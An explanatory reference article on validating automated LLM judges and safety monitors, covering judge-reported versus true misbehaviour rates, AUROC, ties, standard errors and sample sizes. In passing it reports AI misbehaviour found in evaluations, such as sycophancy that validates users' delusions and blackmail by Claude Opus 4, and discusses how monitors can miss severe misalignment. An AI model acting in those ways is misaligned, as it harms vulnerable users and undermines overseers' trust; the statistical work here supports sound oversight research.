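# Validating automated judges of AI behaviour: the area under the ROC curve, human labels and the accuracy a safety claim needs

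## What an automated behaviour judge does and which claims rest on it

An automated behaviour judge is a language model that reads a transcript of a conversation or work by another model, called the target model, and scores how strongly a defined behaviour, such as deceiving the user, is present in it. Most questions about AI behaviour are about frequency, such as how often a model deceives, or whether a new version helps with harmful requests less often than the old one did. Answering them takes hundreds or thousands of transcripts, more than most teams have the staff to read, so a judge reads them instead, and the safety figures that developers publish are often counts of its verdicts. For example, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, it used grading models to score the versions before and after the update. Judges make mistakes,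 which carry over into the counts. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistakes and on the claim the counts are used to support.

The practice grew out of a lower-stakes problem, finding out which chatbots people prefer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could stand in for it. They collected votes on pairs of chatbot answers to 80 questions from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. On the opening question of each conversation, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 was also swayed by the order of the answers, keeping its verdict only 65% of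 the time when the researchers swapped two very similar ones.

That was enough to make model graders respectable, and researchers still use them for much the same reasons. *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a 2026 paper on steering how models reason, justifies using a judge by the need for "cheap, fast, and reproducible evaluations at scale". But the 2023 result concerns helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study largely neglected safety, and they expected that changing the prompt would extend the method to honesty and harmlessness. That may work, but a preference judge only picks the better of two answers, while a behaviour judge has to decide whether a single transcript contains something that may be rare and that the target model may have tried to hide. Good performance on the first task is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the second.

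### From a definition to a published rate

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, covers the whole process. A researcher first writes a definition of the behaviour. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) published results for four behaviours, including delusional sycophancy. Their definition covers an AI that "mirrors or validates and exacerbates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs" when it should bring the conversation back to reality or offer guidance. A model expands this definition into a longer description of the behaviour, then invents scenarios that might bring it out.

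In a scenario based on the paper's own illustration, a user believes that they can communicate telepathically with their pet. A model writes the target model's system prompt (its standing instructions) and the opening message, then plays the user for five turns, adapting to the replies to try to draw out the behaviour. The target might ask with interest what the cat has been saying, play along for two turns, and only then mention that cats are also very good at reading body language. To assess whether the target validated the belief, the judge reads the transcript and gives a score from 1 to 10. The cut-off in the published results is 7, so this conversation would count as delusional sycophancy with a score of 7 but not with a 6.

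Bloom repeats this for 100 transcripts, which make up a suite, and reports the share that score at or above the cut-off. Gupta and colleagues call that share the elicitation rate, which is one example of what this reference calls the judge-reported rate. They ran three suites for each of four behaviours on each of 16 models, for a total of 19,200 transcripts. A person would need 3,200 hours to read them at ten minutes each. Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, after checking it against 40 transcripts they had labelled by hand. For delusional sycophancy, Anthropic published rates of 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.02 for Kimi k2 Thinking and 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

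A figure like 0.88 depends on several choices, including the cut-off. When Gupta and colleagues compared the judge with human labels, they grouped scores of 7 to 10 as "high". The scoring guide in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a later implementation of the same tool, has one band for 5 to 7 and another for 8 to 10, so keeping the old cut-off would split the 5-to-7 band. Borderline transcripts can also cross the cut-off by chance. When Gupta and colleagues had models score the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal.

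A misbehaviour rate also depends on whether the denominator includes refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of several kinds of misbehaviour, includes them where refusing is right and excludes them where the judge needs an answer to compare with a reference. If a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts and misbehaves on 12 of the others, its rate is 12% with refusals included and 20% without them.

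Bloom's scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour. A rate of 0.88 means that the judge marked the behaviour as present in 88% of conversations that another model had steered towards it, not that 88% of ordinary users will meet it. Scores also depend on which model plays the user. When GPT-5 played the user, a target that researchers had instructed to grow ever more peppy scored about one point above the ordinary version, compared with about six points when other models did.

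All of these choices can be perfectly sensible, and the judge can still be wrong about the transcripts in front of it.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

Finding the judge's mistakes requires a reference, usually a human label, which is a person's verdict on whether the transcript shows the behaviour. Transcripts labelled as showing it are positives, and the rest are negatives. Once the cut-off is fixed, each labelled transcript falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and which side of the cut-off its score is on.

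*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) supplies a real example. The paper studies whether harmful material in a model's prompt leads the model to misbehave more broadly, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. As a check on the judge, people labelled 320 outputs without knowing which experimental condition each had come from. The paper gives the results as rates, and working back from those rates gives these counts:

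| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (human label) | 40 | 7 | 47 |
| Negative (human label) | 3 | 270 | 273 |
| Total | 43 | 277 | 320 |

Here the judge missed seven positives and raised three false alarms. The true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of positives that the judge flags (40 of 47, or 85.1%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags (3 of 273, or 1.1%). Specificity is one minus the FPR, or 98.9%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are positives (40 of 43, or 93.0%).

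A judge with high precision can still miss many cases, because precision is calculated only from the transcripts it flags. In a second audit for the same paper, an independent rater reviewed 80 outputs from later experiments, a sample that deliberately included cases near the cut-off. The rater confirmed all 14 of the judge's flags, a precision of 100%, but also found 20 cases that the judge had missed.

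Two more figures come from the table's totals. The true rate is the share of transcripts that show the behaviour: 47 of 320, or 14.7%. The judge-reported rate is the share that the judge flags: 43 of 320, or 13.4%. A short formula connects them:

judge-reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

With the numbers above, true positives contribute 12.5 percentage points to the judge-reported rate and false alarms contribute 0.9. The total is close to the true rate partly because some of the misses and false alarms cancel out, which may not happen elsewhere. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states formally that the judge-reported rate is a biased estimate of the true rate unless it is corrected for the judge's errors. It also notes that evaluations typically publish the uncorrected rate without a confidence interval.

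Every rate in the table except the true rate also belongs to one cut-off. A stricter cut-off leaves the judge with fewer flags, and so with more misses and fewer false alarms, or at best the same number of each. (The area under the ROC curve, AUROC, is a way of describing a judge over all cut-offs at once.)

### Bounds, comparisons and findings of absence

The claim determines which of these errors matter. Nearly all the conclusions that safety documents draw from a judge's counts are bounds, comparisons or findings that a behaviour was absent.

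A bound has the form "this happens in under 5% of cases". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would be flagged for possible harassment before any other safeguard acts. A reader could easily turn that estimate into the bound "less than one turn in a thousand", but OpenAI describes its estimates as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Misses can make a bound false because they lower the judge-reported rate. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 1,000 transcripts and every flag is right. The reported rate is 4%, which is under 5%. But if the judge's TPR is 60%, there are about 67 true cases, and the true rate is 6.7%. False alarms raise the reported rate, so they make a bound harder to establish but don't make it false.

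A comparison is a claim that one model shows a behaviour less than another. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 simulated tasks for its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic also made a comparison in July, when it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit.

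A comparison can survive a fairly poor judge, so long as the judge is equally poor on both models. If TPR and FPR are the same for A and B, the formula above gives

reported gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

and with the rates from the table the reported gap is 84% of the real one, in the right direction. What endangers a comparison is a judge whose error rates differ between the two models. Let both models misbehave in exactly 10% of transcripts, and let the judge catch 90% of A's cases but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B's misbehaviour is subtler. With no false alarms at all, A scores 9% and B scores 7%, and B looks like the safer model.

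*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators report how much the judge's quality differs between the models they compare. It warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make one falsely appear better. OpenAI encountered a similar problem when the share of ChatGPT responses that its grader flagged for fabricated facts appeared to rise from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspected that the step that removes users' identities was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other.

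Another kind of claim is that no cases were found. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had a monitor grade coding sessions for misalignment on a severity scale from 0 to 4, and no session reached level 4. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* makes the better-known claim that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in an evaluation where Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

A judge that flags nothing raises no false alarms, so a finding of absence can be wrong only if the judge missed something. The claim therefore depends entirely on the judge's true positive rate (TPR). *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* contains a small example of such a miss. In one of its four conditions, the judge reported a rate of 0.0% and the human labellers reported 1.3%, which is a single output if the 320 outputs were split evenly. This happened even though the judge's TPR over the whole sample was 85.1%.

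So a reader who sees a count of zero also needs the judge's recall, which OpenAI reports. On 21 internal transcripts that OpenAI had itself labelled as severity 3, the monitor put 97.6% of its readings at that level or higher. On 63 borderline transcripts the figure was 69%. To imitate a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to describe, OpenAI also deleted the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severity 3 cases as severity 3. This result is the most relevant to a claim to have found nothing new and severe, because OpenAI's human reviewers mainly look at levels 3 and 4.

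Even a judge with perfect recall could detect misbehaviour only in the transcripts that someone thought to generate. Anthropic acknowledges in *Teaching Claude why* that its auditing cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

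## How the area under the ROC curve is computed and how precisely it is known

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a judge's TPR (vertical axis) against its FPR (horizontal axis) at every possible cut-off. The name comes from signal detection theory. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarises the curve as one number.

Ten transcripts are enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose a judge that scores from 1 to 10 gives five positives scores of 9, 8, 7, 7 and 4, and five negatives scores of 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1. At a cut-off of 10 it flags nothing. Lowering the cut-off a point at a time produces these rates:

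| Cut-off | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 7 or 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The curve starts in the bottom left corner and ends in the top right. As the cut-off falls, each positive included moves the curve up by a fifth, and each negative moves it right by a fifth. When the cut-off reaches 7, two positives and a negative are included at once, so the curve slants from a TPR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0 to a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. A perfect judge's curve would climb the left edge to the top before moving right, and the area under it would be 1. Random scores give a curve near the diagonal and an area near 0.5.

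The area here is the sum of three vertical slices. Between FPRs of 0 and 0.2, the average height of the curve is 0.6, which contributes 0.12. From 0.2 to 0.4 the height is 0.8, which adds 0.16. From 0.4 to 1 the height is 1, which adds 0.6. The total is 0.88.

### The area as a count of pairs

The same area can be computed without drawing the curve, by comparing every positive with every negative. The five positives and five negatives make 25 pairs. The judge gets one point for each pair in which the positive has the higher score and half a point for each tie. The positives that scored 9 and 8 beat all five negatives, for ten points. The two positives that scored 7 each beat four negatives and tie with one, for nine points in total. The positive that scored 4 beats three negatives, for three points. The judge therefore gets 22 points out of 25, which is an area of 0.88.

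The two methods agree because both add up the share of positives that outscore each negative, with ties counting half. Each negative takes up a fifth of the chart's width, and the average height of the curve over that fifth equals this share. For the negative that scored 7, two of the five positives score higher and two tie, so the share is three fifths, which matches the first slice's average height of 0.6.

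An AUROC of 0.88 therefore means that a randomly chosen positive outscores a randomly chosen negative 88% of the time, counting ties as half a win. It doesn't mean that the judge classifies 88% of transcripts correctly, since that share depends on the cut-off. This judge classifies eight of the ten transcripts correctly at a cut-off of 7 and six at a cut-off of 9.

Statisticians used this pair count well before anyone used it to grade classifiers. In *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, Mann and Whitney (1947) worked out the behaviour of a statistic called U, which counts the cases in which members of one sample exceed members of another (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *U test*). Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the AUROC.

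The link between the count and the curve came from psychology. In a standard signal detection experiment, an observer compares two stimuli, one pure noise and the other a signal mixed with noise, and picks the one with the signal. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, credit Green and Swets's 1966 book with showing that the share of correct picks equals the area under the ROC curve, and Bamber's 1975 paper with connecting that share to the Mann–Whitney statistic. By then radiologists were using the curves to compare imaging systems. Doctors usually rated each scan alone, from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", rather than comparing two at once. The pairs were formed afterwards in the calculation, as they are with a judge's transcript scores. In machine learning, Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area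 Under the ROC Curve*, examined the area as a performance measure for learning algorithms.

### Ties, and judges that use few scores

Counting a tie as half a win is a sensible convention. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) compares it with two alternatives from earlier work by Fawcett, a pessimistic rule that counts every tie as a loss and an optimistic rule that counts every tie as a win. The ten transcripts contain only two tied pairs, so the pessimistic rule gives 0.84, the optimistic rule 0.92 and the usual convention 0.88.

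The gap widens as the judge uses fewer scores. If the ten scores are merged into three grades, with 8 to 10 as high, 4 to 7 as medium and 1 to 3 as low, the judge wins 19 pairs, ties six and loses none. Its AUROC is still 0.88, but counting ties as losses gives 0.76 and counting them as wins gives 1.00. The AUROC didn't change because merging the scores turned two wins and two losses into ties. With other scores, it could rise or fall.

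A judge that answers only yes or no is the extreme case. If the same judge reports only whether a score reaches 7, it wins 16 pairs, ties eight and loses one, and the AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.80. Muschelli shows that for any yes/no answer the usual AUROC reduces to

AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Here both are 0.8. If ties earn nothing, the figure is sensitivity times specificity, or 0.64.

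The way ties are counted can change the verdict on a judge. Muschelli ran one set of yes/no data through software packages in R, Python, SAS and Stata. Nearly all returned an area of 0.604, slightly better than guessing. One of two Stata commands returned 0.364, which looks much worse than guessing, because it gave no credit for ties.

The yes/no judge in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* has a TPR of 85.1% and a specificity of 98.9%, which give an AUROC of 0.92 by the formula above. Counting every tie as a loss would give 0.84, and counting every tie as a win would give almost 1.00. All three figures are computed from the same two rates, so they add no information, and averaging the rates hides the fact that the judge's miss rate (14.9%) is much higher than its false positive rate (1.1%). Muschelli argues that a yes/no predictor should appear as a single point on the chart. Joining that point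 to the corners with straight lines suggests that the judge can achieve other combinations of TPR and FPR, which is true only if someone breaks its ties at random.

An AUROC from a yes/no judge is not comparable with one from a judge that gives graded scores. Muschelli suggests choosing the best cut-off for the graded predictor and then comparing sensitivity and specificity. Ties can also lower the measured area for graded human ratings. In Hanley and McNeil's main example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale. The area was 0.893 when the points on the curve were joined by straight lines, and 0.911 under a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings.

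### Only the order of the scores matters

The pair count depends only on which of two transcripts scores higher. Adding two points to every score, doubling every score or stretching the top of the scale therefore doesn't change the count. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this invariance among the properties that made the measure popular.

It is convenient when judges agree about the order of cases but not about how harsh to be. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, present SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing the safety of models where nobody has built a labelled benchmark. They tested it on ordinary models and on "abliterated" copies, modified versions that no longer refuse harmful requests, and used AUROC to measure how well the safety scores separated the two. Their judges disagreed about the absolute level of the scores, but a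 shift in level doesn't move AUROC, so they could still compare the separation from one judge to the next. (The reference here is which model produced the conversations, not a human label, so these figures don't show agreement with people.)

The same property becomes a weakness once a published rate depends on a cut-off. A second judge that is slightly more lenient at the top of the scale might give the five positives 8, 7, 6, 6 and 4, and the negatives 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1. Every pair comes out as before, so the AUROC is again 0.88. With a cut-off of 7, though, the first judge flags five of the ten transcripts and the second flags two. The reported misbehaviour rate would be 50% with the first judge and 20% with the second, even though the transcripts and the AUROC are the same.

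An AUROC therefore doesn't show whether a score of 7 has the meaning defined in the rubric. To check this, researchers need human labels near the cut-off and must also look at the scores themselves.

### The standard error

An AUROC from a validation set is an estimate. Another sample of transcripts would give a different figure, and the standard error measures how much such figures typically vary. Hanley and McNeil offer a formula that needs only the AUROC and the two sample sizes. Write A for the AUROC, P for the number of positives and N for the number of negatives:

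SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. They are there because the pairs overlap. A single badly scored positive can spoil every pair it belongs to, so 400 pairs built from 40 transcripts carry much less information than 400 separate comparisons would. An evaluator can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from the data or, following Hanley and McNeil, approximate them from A alone:

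Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.88, A² is 0.7744, Q₁ is 0.7857 and Q₂ is 0.8238. With 20 positives and 20 negatives, the numerator is 0.1056 + 19 × 0.0113 + 19 × 0.0494, or about 1.26. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.056. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, with a rough 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUROC.

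| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.056 | 0.77 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.025 | 0.83 to 0.93 |
| 10 | 190 | 0.071 | 0.74 to 1.02 |
| 190 | 10 | 0.038 | 0.81 to 0.95 |

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand for Bloom. With a validation set of that size, even one split evenly between the two classes, a judge with a measured AUROC of 0.88 could thus have a true AUROC anywhere from mediocre to nearly perfect. Halving the standard error takes four times as many transcripts.

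The row with 10 positives and 190 negatives is the most worrying, because random sampling produces this split when 5% of transcripts show the behaviour. It requires as much labelling as the 100-and-100 design, but its standard error is nearly three times as large. Its 1,900 pairs give about as much precision as 21 independent pairs. Adding negatives would hardly help, because even with unlimited negatives, ten positives would still give a standard error of 0.070. Replacing ten of the negatives with positives would reduce it to 0.050.

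In practice the rarer class determines the precision, and for most misbehaviour that class is the positives. If 5% of transcripts are positive, people would have to label about 1,600 randomly sampled transcripts to find the 80 positives needed for a standard error of 0.025. At ten minutes per transcript, that would take 267 hours. Labelling 100 positives and 100 negatives would take 33 hours, if someone could find those positives in advance.

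The yes/no judge from *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* is another example, with 47 positives and 273 negatives. Its AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.026 by the ordinary formula for the error of a proportion. The positives account for more than 98% of the variance.

The last row of the table looks like a counterexample largely because of the shortcut for Q₁ and Q₂. The shortcut assumes that the scores follow negative exponential distributions, with positives more spread out than negatives, so having only ten negatives raises the standard error much less than having only ten positives. If both groups followed bell curves of equal spread, the standard error would be about 0.054 whichever class had only ten members. Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the distributions made little difference to the standard error, which is a fair summary when the classes are the same size, but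 the assumption matters more when they are lopsided. Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, warns that sample-size projections are very sensitive to assumptions about the variance, and that reliable figures for the variance are hard to find before a study begins. A planned standard error is therefore best treated as a rough guide and replaced once the labels are in.

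### DeLong's method and the bootstrap

Once the scores exist, the error can be estimated directly from them without assuming a shape for their distribution. The most common method comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It first calculates each transcript's share of pairs won. In the example, the positives that scored 9 and 8 have a share of 1, the two that scored 7 have 0.9 and the one that scored 4 has 0.6. A negative's share is the fraction of positives that outscore it, and these shares are 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets average 0.88.

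The more the shares vary within a class, the more the estimated area depends on which transcripts happened to be in the sample. The method therefore divides the variance of the positives' shares (0.027) by the number of positives (five), does the same for the negatives (0.032, also over five), and adds the results. The square root of the total is 0.109. Nearly three quarters of the positives' contribution comes from the one transcript that scored 4.

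Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, tested DeLong's method against Hanley and McNeil's and an older one by Bamber, using 5,000 simulated samples for each combination of settings. On a continuous scale, the three gave similar, accurate results with 25 or more cases in each class. On scales of four to eight points, which are closer to a judge's rubric, Hanley and McNeil's error estimates were consistently larger than the others and often too large. DeLong's and Bamber's were usually close to the true error, but too small when the two classes were far apart. When the samples were also small, all three methods understated the error.

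That failure matters here because it affects good judges with small validation sets. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, measured how often DeLong's 95% interval contains the true AUROC. When the true value was about 0.92, the interval contained it only 79% of the time with ten cases in each class, compared with 94% with 100 in each class.

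One problem is that a symmetric interval can extend above 1, the highest possible AUROC. DeLong's interval for the ten transcripts runs from 0.67 to 1.09. Hanley and McNeil note that estimates near 1 have a long tail towards 0.5, so the interval should extend further below the estimate than above it. One remedy is to calculate the interval on the log-odds scale and convert back. For the set with 10 positives and 190 negatives, this changes the interval from 0.74 to 1.02 into 0.66 to 0.96. The conversion doesn't correct a poor estimate of the variance, however. Kampf and colleagues recommend it for a new interval of their own, but in the simulation just described, with ten cases in each class, that interval never contained the true value.

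The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling. A computer draws a new validation set at random from the old one, putting each transcript back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the AUROC, repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Drawing positives and negatives separately keeps the number in each class fixed. The method doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores, and its range never extends above 1.

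The bootstrap can't measure uncertainty, though, when the two groups' scores don't overlap, because the resampled scores can't overlap either. Gautam and colleagues compared ten runs of each safe model with ten of its abliterated copy, and reported 12 AUROCs with bootstrap intervals. Five of the 12 intervals run from 1.000 to 1.000 for this reason. (DeLong's and Hanley and McNeil's formulas also give a standard error of zero in those cases.) Yet if both groups followed bell curves of equal spread and the true AUROC were 0.95, samples of ten and ten would separate perfectly about 18% of the time. A zero-width interval from 20 observations is a sign that the method has too little data to estimate the uncertainty, and a reader should not take it for certainty.

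### Comparing two judges

Showing that one judge is better than another takes a lot of data when each judge is tested on a separate set of transcripts. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 176 positives and 176 negatives per judge to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.900. By the same formula, distinguishing 0.88 from 0.90 takes roughly 1,800 of each per judge. Few validation sets are close to that size, so most small gaps between published AUROCs are uninformative.

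Gautam and colleagues report a gap of this kind. With one of their judges, the AUROC for the smallest targets fell from 0.970 to 0.890 when a larger model conducted the conversations. They explain that the larger model probes harder, which pushes the safe models' scores down towards those of the abliterated ones. This is plausible, and the AUROC also fell for the two larger sizes of target. But the drop of 0.08 would be weak evidence on its own, because it is less than one standard error of the difference, which is about 0.088 by the Hanley–McNeil formula.

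Having both judges score the same transcripts is far more efficient. Hard transcripts tend to be hard for both, so much of the luck of the draw cancels when one AUROC is subtracted from the other. This is the problem that DeLong and colleagues set out to solve. Their method computes each transcript's share of pairs won under both judges, measures how far the two sets of shares move together, and reduces the error of the difference accordingly:

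variance of the difference = variance A + variance B − 2 × covariance

Two judges that rank every transcript identically, like the strict and lenient ones above, are the limiting case. Each judge's area under the curve has a standard error of 0.109 on ten transcripts, but the difference between the two areas is zero, with a standard error of zero.

A medical example gives a more typical saving. *ROC analysis of clustered data with R*, a software guide, reworks a study in which two readers examined the same 65 arteries for disease. Their AUROCs were 0.984 and 0.985, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.010. The standard error of the difference was 0.007, but it would have been about 0.015 if the readers had examined different arteries. If two judges' errors were as closely related as the readers', comparing the judges would take about a fifth as many transcripts as the formula for separate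 samples gives.

The bootstrap can also compare two judges on the same transcripts. For each resample, the computer must draw one new set of transcripts, calculate both judges' AUROCs on it and record the difference. Checking whether two separately published intervals overlap loses the advantage of this pairing, and can hide a difference that the paired comparison would show clearly.

### Several transcripts from one scenario

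All of these methods assume that the transcripts are independent within each class, but evaluation transcripts often aren't. If an evaluator runs one scenario five times, the conversations share a premise, a system prompt and probably the features that make the case easy or hard to judge. A judge that scores one of them wrongly because of the premise is likely to score the others wrongly too. Scoring a single transcript repeatedly shows how consistent the judge is but adds no new cases.

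Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for observations that are correlated within groups. They divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations per group and r is the correlation between observations in the same group. Suppose that 100 positives and 100 negatives come in batches of five, that each batch comes from one scenario and has one label, and that the correlation is 0.5. The divisor is 3, so the set is about as informative as 33 independent positives and 33 independent negatives. For an AUROC of 0.88, the standard error is then about 0.043, but a standard formula that treats the 200 transcripts as independent would give 0.025. If a scenario produces both positives and negatives, the standard error can increase less, because a premise that raises all the scores together does less to change their order.

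Medical researchers met this problem early because one patient can contribute two eyes or many arteries to a study. The 65 arteries in the readers' study came from 36 patients, and the software guide analyses them with a method that Obuchowski published in 1997. That method treats the patient as the unit and allows for correlation between the same patient's arteries. *Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data* describes a simpler method, which picks one observation per patient at random, calculates the AUROC in the ordinary way, repeats this many times and averages the results. For anyone already using the bootstrap, the easiest change is to resample whole scenarios, keeping all the transcripts from each one together.

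What counts as a group depends on how widely the result is meant to apply. Gautam and colleagues ran each model ten times on the same eight Norwegian scenarios, because varying the scenarios would have taken more computing than they had available. Their intervals therefore describe how much the AUROC would vary if someone ran those eight scenarios again. Nobody can calculate from these data how much it would vary with eight different scenarios.

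## What the area leaves out: the cut-off, rare behaviours and other measures of agreement

An AUROC averages over every cut-off that a judge could use, but a published misbehaviour rate comes from just one of them. At that cut-off the judge has one TPR and one FPR, and these determine what it will report, on average, for any true rate. Multiplying out the earlier formula for the judge-reported rate and collecting everything that contains the true rate gives

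judge-reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

In this equation, the reported rate changes linearly with the true rate. It equals the FPR if the behaviour never occurs and the TPR if every transcript shows it, and each extra percentage point of real misbehaviour adds TPR − FPR points.

A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 sounds respectable, and for common behaviours it is. The line gives these figures for it:

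| True rate | Judge-reported rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 90% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

If 1% of transcripts are true positives, a sample of 1,000 contains ten. The judge flags nine of them and about 50 of the 990 negatives, so it reports a rate of 5.9% and only 15% of its flags are right. It would report 5.0% for a model that never misbehaves. Distinguishing the two models would take roughly 11,000 transcripts from each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The judge overstates the rate of misbehaviour when the true rate is below one third, the point where misses and false alarms cancel, and understates it above that.

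False alarms distort ratios more than differences. If one model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts and another in 2%, this judge flags 5.9% and 6.7%, so a doubling looks like a rise of about 15%. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol is also a ratio. If the judge had the same false positive rate for both models, both counts would include false alarms, and the true ratio would favour Astra more than the flags suggest.

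### Choosing a judge by the slope of the line

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive the same line in *Balanced Accuracy* and argue that evaluators should choose judges by its slope, TPR − FPR, which medical statisticians call Youden's J. The slope is the fraction of the true difference between models that appears in their reported rates. For reporting, they prefer balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and specificity, because it ranks judges in the same order and has a more familiar scale. For a judge that answers only yes or no, balanced accuracy equals the AUROC.

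In Collot and colleagues' first example, two judges label 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%. It also has the higher F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall but leaves out the non-violations a judge correctly did not flag. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, and Collot and colleagues call A the right choice.

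A steeper slope helps only if it doesn't add too much noise, as their second example shows. Judge A catches 25% of violations and flags 2.5% of negatives, while Judge B catches 20% and flags no negatives. A has the steeper slope, 0.225 against 0.20, and they again prefer it. But suppose the judges are used to compare two models with true violation rates of 1% and 2%. A would flag about 2.7% and 3.0% of transcripts, mostly false alarms, and B would flag 0.2% and 0.4%. Detecting the difference with the same confidence would take about seven times as many transcripts with A as with B.

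Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated contests between three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best in 75.2% of contests, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's TPR and FPR at random from between 0 and 1, and the models' true rates from between 1% and 50%. The result is therefore good evidence for using balanced accuracy when behaviours are common and judges are poor. For a behaviour that occurs once in several hundred transcripts, a low FPR matters more than a slightly higher balanced accuracy.

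### How little an AUROC fixes

A reader who has only the AUROC can't use the line, because the same AUROC is compatible with many pairs of TPR and FPR. Deriving a pair from the AUROC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The standard choice is the equal-variance normal model, in which the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of the same width, and judges differ only in the distance between the two centres.

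Write Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse lookup. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is then

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

and the TPR at any chosen FPR is

TPR = Φ(d − Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR))

For an AUROC of 0.90, d is 1.81. To let through only 5% of negatives, the cut-off must sit 1.64 standard deviations above their centre. That is 0.17 below the centre of the positives, so 57% of positives score above it. Other combinations work the same way:

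| AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Under this model, a judge needs an AUROC of about 0.98, not 0.90, to catch 90% of positives at a 5% FPR. A judge with an AUROC of 0.90 misses 70% of positives when the cut-off is strict enough to hold the FPR to 1%.

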